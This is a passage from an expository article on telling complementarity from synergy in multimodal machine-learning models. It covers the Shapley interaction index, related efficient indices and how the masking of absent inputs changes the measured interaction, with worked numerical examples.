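# Complementarity and Synergy in Multimodal Models, and Their Measurement with Shapley Interaction Indices

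## What a model can gain from a second modality

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes in more than one kind of data, such as a photograph and its caption, or a microscope slide of a tumour and a profile of which genes are active in it. Such a model often predicts better than one that uses a single kind of data. It can do so by adding up separate evidence from each input (complementarity) or by using a pattern that exists only in the combination (synergy). Both can raise accuracy, so a gain in accuracy does not show which one is responsible. Shapley interaction indices, a tool from cooperative game theory, offer a way to tell them apart in a trained model by comparing its output given both inputs with its output given each one alone and given neither.

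### Modalities, fusion and additive scores

A *modality* is a kind of input, such as text, images or sound. Liang (2026), in *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence*, also includes touch, smell, thermal imaging, satellite pictures, laboratory tests and many others. No sharp line divides a modality from any other group of input variables, and Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, call the distinction "largely semantic". Examples from older work on choosing input variables therefore apply to modalities too. That work has the clearest examples of complementarity and synergy, and they involve only two numbers.

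*Fusion* is the step where a network combines its modalities. *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2025) classifies fusion by where it happens. Early fusion merges the data at the input. Intermediate fusion merges them inside the network, typically after an *encoder* for each modality has turned the raw data into a list of numbers. Late fusion trains a separate model for each modality and combines only the outputs. Rheude and colleagues describe their baseline as late fusion, but it is intermediate fusion by these definitions, because a Transformer (the attention-based network behind modern language models) sits on top of the encoders and can relate any modality to any other.

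A classifier scores each class before choosing one. The score is usually the *logit*, or log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the class's probability. A probability of 50% is a logit of 0, 73% is a logit of 1, and 88% is a logit of 2. Logits can be any real number, so a model can add and subtract them freely, which it can't do with probabilities.

A model is *additive* if its score is a sum of one function per modality, f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b). In an additive model of images and text, each image contributes a fixed amount to the score, whatever text comes with it (Hessel and Lee, 2020, *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*). Any departure from additivity, upward or downward, is an *interaction*. Answering questions about pictures requires interactions because the picture's effect on the answer depends on the question. A photograph of a red car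 should push the answer towards "yes" if the question is whether the car is red, and towards "no" if the question is whether it is blue.

Where a model fuses its modalities doesn't determine whether it is additive. Hessel and Lee point out that a linear model trained on concatenated text and image features is additive, even though it receives both at once, because its weighted sum splits into a text part and an image part. *BioSync* (2026), a paper on wearable health sensors, also notes that such a model has no products across modalities unless someone adds them by hand. A late-fusion model that sums logits is additive, but one that passes the separate outputs through a small network need not be.

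### Three things that can happen to the score

Suppose a trained model gives a diagnosis a logit of 0 when it has neither the scan nor the blood test. The scan alone raises the logit by 1, and the blood test alone raises it by 2. The gain from adding the second modality depends on the logit when the model has both.

If the logit with both inputs is 3, the gains have simply added, and the second modality has brought *complementarity*. If it is 2.2, the blood test added 2 by itself but only 1.2 once the scan was included. The interaction is −0.8, which indicates *redundancy*, an overlap between the modalities. If the logit is 5, then 2 of those units come from neither input separately, and the model shows *synergy*. Liang gives everyday examples of redundancy and synergy. A smile during an obviously funny joke repeats what the words already convey, while sarcasm comes across through a clash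 between words and tone that neither carries alone.

These definitions apply to a single trained model with some of its inputs withheld. How to withhold an input from a network that expects it is a separate problem. Comparing separate models, each trained on one modality, can give a different answer, as the examples below show.

### Two noisy sensors

For example, two sensors, A and B, might measure the same yes-or-no condition, which is present half the time. Each sensor reads 0.5 on average when the condition is present and −0.5 when it is absent, and each reading has its own random Gaussian error with variance 1. With one sensor, the best rule is to answer "present" whenever the reading is above zero. This rule fails only when the error exceeds half a standard deviation in the wrong direction, so it is right 69.1% of the time.

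With both sensors, the best rule is to add the readings and see whether the sum is above zero. The sum averages +1 or −1, and its error has a standard deviation of √2, so the rule is right with probability Φ(1/√2) ≈ 76.0%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

So the second sensor buys almost seven points of accuracy, and there is no interaction at all. The log-odds that a reading a supports is

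½(a + 0.5)² − ½(a − 0.5)² = a,

and for the pair of readings it is a + b. A neural network of any size, trained on any amount of this data, could at best rediscover addition.

Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) introduced the original version of this example in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, with the class centres twice as far apart. They used it to show that two variables that look like duplicates can still be more useful together than either is alone, because averaging n independent readings reduces the error by a factor of √n. Accuracy approaches 100% as more sensors like these are added. Four give 84.1% and sixteen give 97.7%, and the best rule is still to add up the readings.

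Whether a gain counts as additive depends on the scale. The two sensors' logits add exactly, but each sensor alone is 19.1 points more accurate than guessing and the two together are only 26.0 points more accurate, well short of the 38.2 points that the separate gains sum to. An analysis of interactions in accuracy would therefore find redundancy.

Guyon and Elisseeff then consider correlated errors. If the sensors share part of their error, a second reading adds less, and if they share all of it, the second reading adds nothing. If the errors tend to be opposite, they cancel in the sum, and the pair does better than two independent sensors would. In another variant, one of the variables carries no signal. For example, a second microphone that picks up only the background hum carries no information about what the speaker said, but subtracting its output from the first microphone's removes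 some of the noise.

In all these variants the best score is still a weighted sum, as it is whenever the readings are Gaussian and their errors have the same spread and correlation in both classes. A modality can therefore be useless alone but useful alongside another without any interaction in the model. Overlap in the data may also produce no negative interaction, because a well-fitted model accounts for it by giving both inputs smaller weights.

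### Exclusive-or

The standard example of synergy is exclusive-or (XOR). Modality A holds one random bit and modality B another, and the label is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Either bit alone leaves both labels equally likely, so a model given one modality gets 50% accuracy, while a model given both can get 100%.

No additive score g(a) + h(b) can be positive when two binary inputs differ and negative when they match. The mismatched pairs require g(0) + h(1) > 0 and g(1) + h(0) > 0, and the matched pairs require g(0) + h(0) < 0 and g(1) + h(1) < 0. Adding the first two inequalities makes g(0) + g(1) + h(0) + h(1) positive, but adding the other two makes the same sum negative. An additive score with a cut-off can get at most three of the four combinations right, for instance by answering 1 for everything except a pair of zeros.

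The accuracies, using the best rule in each case, come out as follows:

| Set-up | A alone | B alone | Both | Log-odds under the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors with independent errors | 69.1% | 69.1% | 76.0% | a + b |
| Sensors with errors correlated at 0.5 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 71.8% | 0.67(a + b) |
| Sensors with errors correlated at −0.5 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 84.1% | 2(a + b) |
| B reads only noise, correlated at 0.8 with A's error | 69.1% | 50% | 79.8% | 2.8a − 2.2b |
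| XOR of two bits | 50% | 50% | 100% | no sum works |

Guyon and Elisseeff drew XOR as four clouds of points at the corners of a square, with diagonally opposite clouds in the same class. The classes overlap completely along either axis alone. Researchers who build interaction measures now test them on XOR data because they know in advance that nearly everything the model does on it should register as interaction. Wenderoth and colleagues did this with modalities of around 100 features each.

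### Why a better result is poor evidence of synergy

As the pair of independent sensors shows, a model can do better with two modalities than with one without finding a pattern across them. Yet Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, note that work on cancer prognosis still commonly credits the gains from fusion to learned interactions. They object that a model which combines independent signals would improve too. For images and text, the expectation of interactions is older. Hessel and Lee trace it to semiotics, the study of signs, where Roland Barthes's idea of "meaning multiplication" is that a picture and its caption can mean more together than they do separately. That may well be true, but a given model may not make use of it. Hessel and Lee recall an early challenge in answering questions about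 images on which one method did well while ignoring the images entirely.

A slightly better method is to compare a simple multimodal model with one that can represent interactions, and attribute the difference in performance to the interactions. But the second model is also more flexible within each modality. If the true score is a² + b, a neural network will easily beat a linear model even though a² + b is additive. Hessel and Lee also warn that the differences are often small enough to come from tuning the training settings, from random seeds, or from the number of models tried.

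Rheude and colleagues tested how reliable such differences are. They reimplemented 19 published fusion methods and ran them on nine datasets with 2 to 23 modalities, using the same tuning and cross-validation protocol throughout. None of the methods reliably beat the simple baseline. The most promising had about a 30% probability of being better by more than one percentage point. Even the baseline's advantage over the best single modality was uncertain, with a 53% probability that the baseline was better by more than one point and a 41% probability that it was worse by more than one point.

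They also re-examined AUG, a recent method whose published lead over its rivals included results on a dataset of videos of actors expressing emotions. The original evaluation used the test data to pick the final model, and clips of the same actors appeared in both the training and test sets. After they fixed both faults and tuned the settings, the simple baseline matched or beat AUG.

Interactions may still be useful despite this result. The baseline contains a Transformer and can learn them as well as its competitors can, and Rheude and colleagues did not test vision-language models or large-scale pretraining. Their result concerns how models are compared. If a reported lead over a simpler model often disappears under equal treatment, it can't support a claim about what the winning model learned.

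### What hangs on the difference

Swift and colleagues argue that if a model is additive, simple fusion suffices and each modality's contribution can be explained separately. With such a model, hospitals that cannot pool their patients' data could also train encoders separately and share only risk scores. A model that relies on synergy needs a fusion step that can represent it and an explanation that covers both inputs together. In *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence*, Liang (2024) considers the earlier decision of which modality to collect. A second sensor with independent errors is useful for every patient, but the second bit of an XOR is useless for any patient whose first bit is missing.

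Only some of this follows from additivity, however. In the example where sensor B reads only noise, the best score, 2.8a − 2.2b, is additive, so simple fusion is enough. But the B side could not be trained separately, because an encoder trained only on B and the labels would learn nothing, and the weight of −2.2 makes sense only alongside A. Explaining B separately can also mislead, because a high reading on B lowers the model's score but is not, on its own, evidence against the condition.

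Separate training is safe under a stronger assumption, that the modalities are independent of each other once the class is known. Bayes' rule then gives

log-odds(a, b) = prior log-odds + evidence from a + evidence from b,

where the evidence from a is the logarithm of how much likelier a is under one class than under the other. Each term can come from data on one modality alone. An interaction measure checks for additivity in the model and not for this independence in the data, so a low reading supports simple fusion more firmly than it supports training the encoders apart.

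### A clash of vocabularies

The word "complementary" means nearly the opposite in some neighbouring fields. Multicriteria decision theory studies how people weigh several criteria in one choice. In that field, *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick, 2008) calls two criteria complementary when satisfying both is worth more than the sum of satisfying each. It calls this a positive interaction, and it calls the criteria substitutive when the whole is worth less than the sum. Economists similarly call a left and a right shoe complements. Machine-learning papers that make the distinction, such as that of Swift and colleagues, call the positive interaction synergy and use "complementarity" when there is no interaction. The two uses are easy to confuse because the Shapley interaction index came to machine learning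 from this literature on games and decisions.

Many multimodal papers don't distinguish complementarity from synergy, or do so only partly. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) first calls modalities complementary in the broad sense that one often clears up what is ambiguous in another. It then separates modalities that repeat each other, modalities that carry something the other lacks, and predictions that only the combination makes possible. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2026) uses "complementarity" for both kinds of gain. In its test of complementarity, the XOR of two modalities encodes a bit that determines which modality carries the label. The models reached 49% and 54% on the single modalities and 88% on the two together, which is synergy. Elsewhere, the paper uses "complementarity" for what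 an ensemble gains when its members make different mistakes, which averaging is enough to achieve.

Some papers quantify complementarity. *Complementarity-Supervised Spectral-Band Routing for Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (2026) measures a modality's complementarity by comparing performance with and without that modality. On this measure, the second of two independent sensors scores 6.9 points and the second XOR bit scores 50, but the scores don't show that the two gains differ in kind. *Complementarity-driven Representation Learning for Multi-modal Knowledge Graph Completion* (2025) treats complementary information as information that doesn't overlap, and estimates the overlap. Two random XOR bits share no information, so by this standard they are more complementary than two sensors tracking the same condition.

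"Synergy" also has a meaning in information theory, where it is the amount of information about the label that the inputs provide only jointly. The sensor that reads only noise supplies some synergy in this sense, even though the best score in that example is a weighted sum of the inputs.

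## How the pairwise Shapley interaction index works

In game theory, a cooperative game assigns a number to every group of players, such as the money the group could earn by working together. A trained model can be treated as a cooperative game whose players are the model's inputs. The *value function*, v(S), gives the model's score when only the inputs in the set S are present. A model that takes a scan and a blood test has four scores: one for neither input, one for each input alone, and one for both. A model with n inputs has 2ⁿ scores. The scores depend on what replaces a missing input, but the formula for the index is the same for any replacement.

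### The Shapley value

When player i joins a set S, the score changes by v(S ∪ i) − v(S). This is i's *marginal contribution* to S, and it usually depends on who is already there. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages it over all the orders in which the players could join:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The weight is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

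*SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) explains that this formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. *Linearity* means that if one game is the sum of two others, each player's value is the sum of its values in those two. *Dummy* gives zero to a player who never changes the score. *Symmetry* means that the players' names and numbering don't affect their values. *Efficiency* requires the values to add up to v(all) − v(none), the total change in the score.

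*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses the example of a model that outputs a risk score of 80 if a patient has both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average score is 20 over all patients, 40 over those with a fever, and 40 over those with a cough. If these averages are used as the scores when one or both symptoms are unknown, a fever adds 20 if it is considered first and 40 if it is considered after the cough. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 30, and the cough's is the same. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the 60-point rise from 20 to 80 between the two symptoms, an even split was the most common answer.

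But the even split doesn't show that the symptoms interact. An additive model with scores of 20, 50, 50 and 80 would also give each symptom 30. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that Shapley values alone are not enough to tell whether a model adds up separate effects or relies on complex interactions.

### The second difference

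To find the interaction, compare what the cough adds with and without the fever. It adds 40 with the fever and 20 without it, a difference of 20. In general, the *second difference* of players i and j, when the players in S are already present, is

Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ ij) − v(S ∪ i) − v(S ∪ j) + v(S).

The interaction is the same whether we measure how j changes i's contribution or how i changes j's. For the additive model, it is 80 − 50 − 50 + 20 = 0.

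A negative second difference can mean either that two inputs are redundant or that one cancels the other's effect. Suppose each input alone raises the score from 0 to 1, and the score is still 1 with both. The second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and the inputs are redundant. Now suppose the first input alone raises the score to 1, the second alone does nothing, and the score with both is 0. The second difference is again −1, but here the second input cancels the first one's effect. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) criticises Shapley-based interaction indices for not distinguishing these cases. Checking the score for each input alone distinguishes them.

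Redundancy can also produce a positive value. If each input alone lowers the score from 0 to −1, and both together also give −1, the second difference is −1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 1. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) saw this in a model of Boston house prices. When the predicted price was below average, the features' separate effects were negative and their interactions positive, probably because the features were correlated. A positive value can therefore be safely read as synergy only when the inputs do not both lower the score.

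### Averaging over the other players

With two players there is one second difference. With more, each pair has one for every set of the other players, 2ⁿ⁻² in all, and they needn't agree. The *Shapley interaction index* (SII) is a weighted average of them:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! × Δᵢⱼ(S),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out both i and j.

The weights come from merging i and j into a single player and putting the resulting n − 1 players in random order. The weight of S is the probability that exactly the members of S come before the merged pair. Each size of S therefore gets the same total weight, 1/(n − 1), split equally among the sets of that size. With three players, the index is the plain average of the second differences with and without the third player. With four, the empty set gets 1/3, each of the two remaining players alone gets 1/6, and the two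 together get 1/3.

Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, also express the index as an integral, which amounts to another way of drawing S. Pick a number x at random between 0 and 1, let each other player be present with probability x, and take the second difference. Its long-run average is the SII. (Fixing x at one half gives a related measure, the Banzhaf interaction index.)

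Guillermo Owen defined this index for pairs in 1972. According to Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later, and Grabisch then extended it to groups of more than two. In 1999, Grabisch and Roubens added a set of axioms that only this formula satisfies. They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had considered interaction in cooperative game theory before, although they cite Owen's 1972 paper for the mathematics behind this integral.

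### Where the formula comes from

The derivation applies the axioms one at a time. By linearity, the index for a pair must be a weighted sum of the scores v(T). Under the dummy axiom, a player who adds the same amount to every group has no interaction with anyone. The scores must therefore appear in the combination Δᵢⱼ(S), because any other combination would give some such player a nonzero interaction. By symmetry, the weight of each second difference depends only on the number of players in S.

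The weights come from a fourth axiom, *recursion*. It defines the interaction of i and j as the Shapley value of i in a game where j is always present, minus the Shapley value of i in a game where j is always absent. Both games have n − 1 players, so in both, i's contribution to S has the weight |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!. Subtracting one Shapley value from the other gives the formula for the SII.

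One objection to recursion is that it assumes the answer, because once the Shapley values are fixed, it determines the index for every pair without the other axioms. Fujimoto and colleagues call recursion "tailor-made" and replace it with a condition about partnerships, which are groups whose members contribute nothing until all of them are present. Such a group acts like a single player, so its interaction should equal the value that a single player would have in its place. With this condition and more standard axioms, they arrive at the same index. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, also object to recursion but conclude that a different index is needed.

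### The accounts for two modalities

Swift and colleagues illustrate the two-player case with a model that scores a cancer patient's risk from a microscope slide and a profile of gene activity. The score is 0 with neither input, 0.4 with the slide, 0.6 with the gene profile and 1.05 with both. The only possible S is the empty set, which has a weight of 1, so the SII is simply the second difference:

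1.05 − 0.4 − 0.6 + 0 = 0.05.

The Shapley values are

slide: ½ × 0.4 + ½ × (1.05 − 0.6) = 0.425,

genes: ½ × 0.6 + ½ × (1.05 − 0.4) = 0.625.

The two Shapley values already sum to 1.05, because each contains half of the interaction. Adding the 0.05 to them would count the interaction twice and give 1.10, more than the total rise in the model's score. Subtracting each player's half of the interaction from its Shapley value leaves the *main effects*, 0.4 for the slide and 0.6 for the genes, so that 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.05 = 1.05. With more players, the main effect of i is φᵢ − ½ Σ Iᵢⱼ, summed over all the other players j.

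Swift and colleagues give slightly different numbers. They list contributions of 0.425 and 0.6 and an interaction of 0.025, which add up to 1.05. But their formula gives 0.625 for the genes, not 0.6, which raises the sum to 1.075. The difference is small here, but any percentage that compares the interaction with the other terms will be affected by the double counting.

Their interaction is 0.025 instead of 0.05 because their two-player formula has a factor of ½, although the general formula in the same paper does not. The halved version comes from Lundberg and colleagues, who arrange the results in a square table with a row and a column for every input. Each pair appears twice, as (i, j) and (j, i), and each entry gets half of the SII. The main effects go on the diagonal. Each row then adds up to that input's Shapley value, here 0.4 + 0.025 = 0.425, and the whole table adds up to the change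 in the score.

Halving makes less sense when each pair appears only once. *MultiSHAP* (2025) uses the halved index in a table with a row for each image patch and a column for each word, so the table sums to half the total interaction between patches and words. Halving does not change the signs or the ranking of the pairs, but the sizes are not comparable with those from a paper that uses the full index.

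The convention also matters for main effects. *MSCR* (2026), a paper on training multimodal networks, defines a modality's main effect as its Shapley value minus its interactions with the other modalities. This definition is correct if the interactions are halved. With the full index, the slide's main effect would be 0.375, although the slide alone raises the score by 0.4.

### When zero means additive

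If a value function is additive, the index is zero for every pair. Additive here means that each player k adds a fixed amount cₖ, so that v(S) is v(none) plus the amounts of the players in S. The second difference is then

(cᵢ + cⱼ) − cᵢ − cⱼ + 0 = 0

for every S, since v(none) and the amounts of the players in S cancel. A weighted average of zeros is zero.

For two players, the index is a single second difference, so if it is zero, the gain from both players equals the sum of their separate gains. With three or more players, the index averages several second differences, which can cancel, so it can be zero even when some of them are not.

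Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of majority voting, in which three players earn 1 if at least two of them are present and 0 otherwise. Without the third player, the second difference for the first two is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because neither earns anything alone. With the third player, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either of them is then enough. The SII averages these two values, so it is zero for all three pairs, even though no player earns anything alone.

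This doesn't require such a contrived game. Tsai and colleagues describe a task for eleven people in which a person working alone earns nothing, while a team of two or more earns 1 per member minus a penalty of 0.1 for each pair of members. For any two people, the second difference is 1.9 if nobody else is there and −1.1 if one other person is. With two or more others it is −0.1. Each of the ten possible sizes of S has a weight of 1/10, so the SII is

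(1.9 − 1.1 − 8 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.

The boost from getting the first team together exactly hides the friction in every larger one.

For a model with two modalities, an index of zero means that the four scores for that input are exactly additive. For a model with three, the second differences are worth examining separately, since each pair has only two and both come from the eight scores already used to compute the SII.

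### How a three-way interaction spreads over the pairs

The opposite problem arises when a three-player game has value 1 if all three players are present and 0 otherwise. For any pair, the second difference is 0 without the third player and 1 with it, so the SII is 1/2. The SIIs of the three pairs add up to 1.5, although the game is worth only 1.

The partnership condition explains the half. Merging two of the three players creates a two-player game in which each side needs the other, so by symmetry each side gets half. Merging a different pair creates a different game, so the halves from the three games need not add up to the value of the original one.

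A general account needs the *Harsanyi dividend*, which mathematicians call the *Möbius transform*. The dividend of a set S is the part of its score that its smaller subsets do not explain:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

For a pair, the dividend is the second difference with no other players present. In the cancer example, the dividends are 0.4 for the slide, 0.6 for the genes and 0.05 for the pair. The dividends of all the subsets of S, including the empty set, sum to v(S), so together the dividends describe the game completely. But a game with n players has 2ⁿ dividends, over a million for twenty players, and Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, note that this makes them hard to interpret. The Shapley value condenses them by dividing each dividend equally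 among the members of its group.

Grabisch and Roubens show that, in the SII, a group of t players contributes 1/(t − 1) of its dividend to each pair inside it. The group contains t(t − 1)/2 pairs, so its dividend counts t/2 times in total. The dividend of a pair counts once, that of a group of three counts one and a half times, and that of a group of ten counts five times. No single correction factor can fix this overcounting, because its extent depends on the size of the groups that interact, which is usually unknown.

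### What efficiency costs

The efficiency axiom for interactions requires the scores of all single players and all pairs to add up to v(all) − v(none). The SII can't satisfy it in general. Its scores for single players are their Shapley values, and Tsai and colleagues observe that these already add up to that total, so the pair scores would have to sum to zero. Swift and colleagues list efficiency among the properties of their measure, but it holds only if they combine the interaction with the main effects instead of the Shapley values.

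The SII's values don't have to add up to the total score if they are only used to measure how much, on average, one player changes another's contribution. But if the aim is to measure how much of the score comes from interactions, they should. Three alternative indices meet this requirement.

The *n-Shapley values* of Bordt and von Luxburg cover groups of up to n players, where n is now a limit chosen by the user. With a limit of two, each pair's value is its SII, and each single player's value is its main effect instead of its Shapley value. In the game that needs all three players, each single player gets 1/3 − ½ × (½ + ½) = −1/6, and the values for the pairs and single players add up to 3 × ½ − 3 × 1/6 = 1.

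The *Shapley-Taylor index* of Dhamdhere and colleagues gives each single player the value it adds on its own, v(i) − v(none). For a pair, it averages the second difference over all orders of the players, with the pair's members placed separately. In each order, the second difference is taken for the set of players who come before both members. In the same game, this difference is 1 only when the player outside the pair comes first, which happens in a third of the orders. Each pair therefore gets 1/3, while each single player gets 0.

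*Faith-Shap*, from Tsai and colleagues, fits scores to single players and pairs so that the scores within each group add up to nearly v. The sums must equal v for the empty group and the full group, and weighted least squares determines the rest. For the three-player game, this gives 1/2 for each pair and −1/6 for each single player, the same as the n-Shapley values. These scores add up to −1/6 for a group of one and +1/6 for a group of two, although v is 0 for both. The Shapley-Taylor scores match v exactly for one player but add up to 1/3 for two, and their total squared error is twice as large.

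When there are four players and all of them have to be present, each of the three methods gives a different result. The table compares them with the SII, whose scores for single players are the Shapley values.

| Index | Three players, worth 1 only with all three | Four players, worth 1 only with all four | Three players, worth 1 with any two |
|---|---|---|---|
| SII | single 1/3, pair 1/2 | single 1/4, pair 1/3 | single 1/3, pair 0 |
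| n-Shapley, limit of two | single −1/6, pair 1/2 | single −1/4, pair 1/3 | single 1/3, pair 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | single 0, pair 1/3 | single 0, pair 1/6 | single 0, pair 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | single −1/6, pair 1/2 | single −1/5, pair 3/10 | single 1/3, pair 0 |

The n-Shapley values satisfy efficiency by allowing main effects that can have the wrong sign. In the games that need every player, no player ever lowers the score, yet each single player gets a negative value. Dhamdhere and colleagues make the same criticism using a model in which each of three features adds 1 and all three together add a further c. They give the main effect as 1 − c/3, which turns negative when c exceeds 3, but their formula gives 1 − c/6, which turns negative when c exceeds 6. Their criticism still holds because each feature alone adds 1.

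Shapley-Taylor avoids this because it assigns larger groups' dividends only to pairs, a rule that Dhamdhere and colleagues call the *interaction distribution* axiom. As a result, a single player's score reflects only what that player achieves alone. In the eleven-person task, a person alone earns nothing, so every single score is 0. The whole team earns 5.5, which is split equally among the 55 pairs, so each pair scores +0.1 even though its members get in each other's way in nearly every team. If the penalty rises to 0.2, the whole team earns 0 and the index is zero for every person and every pair. Faith-Shap gives about 0.95 per person and −0.09 per pair with the smaller penalty, and about 0.95 and −0.19 with the larger one, which is much closer to how the task works.

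Faith-Shap gives up recursion and, as a result, the simple link to Shapley values. Its scores for single players depend on the maximum group size the user chooses, and Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues note that these lower-order scores have no known simple formula in terms of second differences. It also does not solve the problem of cancellation. In the majority game it gives zero for every pair, as the SII does. Faith-Shap gives this zero despite being efficient, whereas Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute the SII's zero to its lack of efficiency.

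For pairs, these indices all average the same second differences but weight them differently. With four players, the SII gives a weight of 1/3 to each possible number of other players present (none, one or two). Shapley-Taylor gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so it favours contexts with fewer other players. Faith-Shap gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If no group larger than a pair has a nonzero dividend, the second difference is the same in every context and the weights don't affect the result. This is always true with two players. For the slide and the gene profile, all three efficient methods return 0.4, 0.6 and 0.05.

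## How the absent modality is replaced

A network that expects a slide and a gene profile can't produce an output from the slide alone. Its layers multiply every input number by a weight, so something has to fill the positions where the gene profile would go. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that a machine-learning model doesn't come with a value function v(S), so the user has to construct one from the model, the data distribution and the input. The same network can show a positive interaction, a negative one or none, depending on how v(S) is constructed.

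One option is to train a new network for each set of inputs. Fumagalli and colleagues note that the scores then also reflect the fitting procedure, and that the scores describe several networks when the aim is to explain one. The usual choice is *masking*, which keeps the trained network and replaces the absent input. Wenderoth and colleagues use masking because retraining is inefficient.

### Three kinds of masking

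Write F for the network's score, x for the input to be explained, x_S for the part of it that is present, and −S for the absent part. Fumagalli and colleagues define three value functions:

baseline: v(S) = F(x_S, b_−S)

marginal: v(S) = E[F(x_S, X_−S)]

conditional: v(S) = E[F(X) | X_S = x_S]

*Baseline* masking inserts a fixed value b, such as a black image, an empty caption or the average gene profile, so each score takes one run of the network. *Marginal* masking inserts values from other samples, regardless of the input that is present, and averages the network's scores. If both modalities are absent, both replacements come from the same sample, so v(neither) is the network's average score over real pairs. *Conditional* masking also averages scores, but inserts only values that are likely given the input that is present. For a slide of an aggressive tumour, it would use gene profiles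 that tend to accompany such slides.

Each kind of masking gives a *functional ANOVA* (analysis of variance), a method from statistics for writing a function as a constant plus one term for each input and each group of inputs. For two modalities,

F(a, b) = f₀ + f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b).

The constant f₀ is v(neither). The term f₁(a) is the change from f₀ when only a is present, and f₂(b) is the same for b. The last term is the remainder, which is the second difference. The four terms add up to F under any masking, but the masking determines how much of F is assigned to the last term.

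Fumagalli and colleagues prove when baseline, marginal and conditional masking agree. If F is linear, marginal masking gives the same result as a baseline set at the average input. If the inputs are independent, conditional masking gives the same result as marginal masking. All three agree if the inputs are independent and F is multilinear, meaning that F changes linearly with each input when the others stay fixed, as the product ab does.

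### An additive model with correlated inputs

Take F = x₁ + x₂, where both inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. At the point (1, 1), the four scores are:

| Masking | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2 | −1.6 |

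Under conditional masking, knowing that x₁ is 1 raises the expected value of x₂ from 0 to 0.8, so v(first) is 1.8. By symmetry, v(second) is also 1.8. The second difference is then 2 − 1.8 − 1.8 + 0 = −1.6, even though the model only adds x₁ and x₂.

The same thing happens with any additive score g(a) + h(b). Baseline and marginal masking replace h(b) with a constant, which cancels out of the second difference. Conditional masking replaces it with the expected value of h(b) given a, which changes with a. An additive value function still has zero interaction, but conditional masking can give an additive network a value function that isn't additive.

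Even the sign is hard to interpret, because it depends on the inputs and on the sign of their correlation. In this example, the second difference is −0.8(x₁ + x₂), so it is −1.6 at (1, 1), zero at (1, −1) and +1.6 at (−1, −1). If the correlation is −0.8 instead, the signs reverse, and the interaction at (1, 1) is +1.6.

This matters for complementarity because two modalities that each help to predict the same label usually correlate. For example, the best score for the two sensors with independent errors is a + b, but their readings correlate because both tend to be higher when the condition is present. If one sensor reads 1, the expected reading of the other is 0.23. When both read 1, conditional masking therefore gives scores of 0, 1.23, 1.23 and 2. The interaction is −0.46, so the standard case of complementarity would count as redundancy.

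Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give an even simpler example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Their model, F = x₁, ignores x₂, which is always a copy of the fair random bit x₁. At (1, 1), conditional masking gives ½ when both inputs are masked and 1 otherwise, so x₂ gets a Shapley value of ¼ and the second difference is −½. Marginal masking gives 1 when x₁ is present and ½ when it is masked, so x₂'s Shapley value and the second difference are both zero. The credit that x₂ gets under conditional masking doesn't violate the dummy axiom because, as Janzing and colleagues explain, the axiom applies to the value function and not to F.

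Marginal masking is therefore suited to testing what the function computes, particularly whether it adds the inputs' effects or makes them interact. Conditional masking can show how much the inputs overlap, but its results mix that overlap with any interaction inside the network.

### XOR and the choice of baseline

A fixed baseline avoids the problem with correlations but can miss an interaction completely. For example, suppose F is the XOR of two bits, the input is (1, 0), and the baseline is (0, 0). The score is F(0, 0) = 0 with neither bit present, F(1, 0) = 1 with only the first, F(0, 0) = 0 with only the second, and F(1, 0) = 1 with both. The second difference is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0.

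The second bit is already 0, so replacing it with 0 changes nothing, and an input whose removal has no effect can't interact with anything. If the replacements are fair coin flips instead, the scores are ½, ½, ½ and 1, and the second difference is 1 − ½ − ½ + ½ = +½.

The other baselines show where the half comes from. XOR can be written as a + b − 2ab, and for such a function the interaction under baseline masking is

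−2 (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂).

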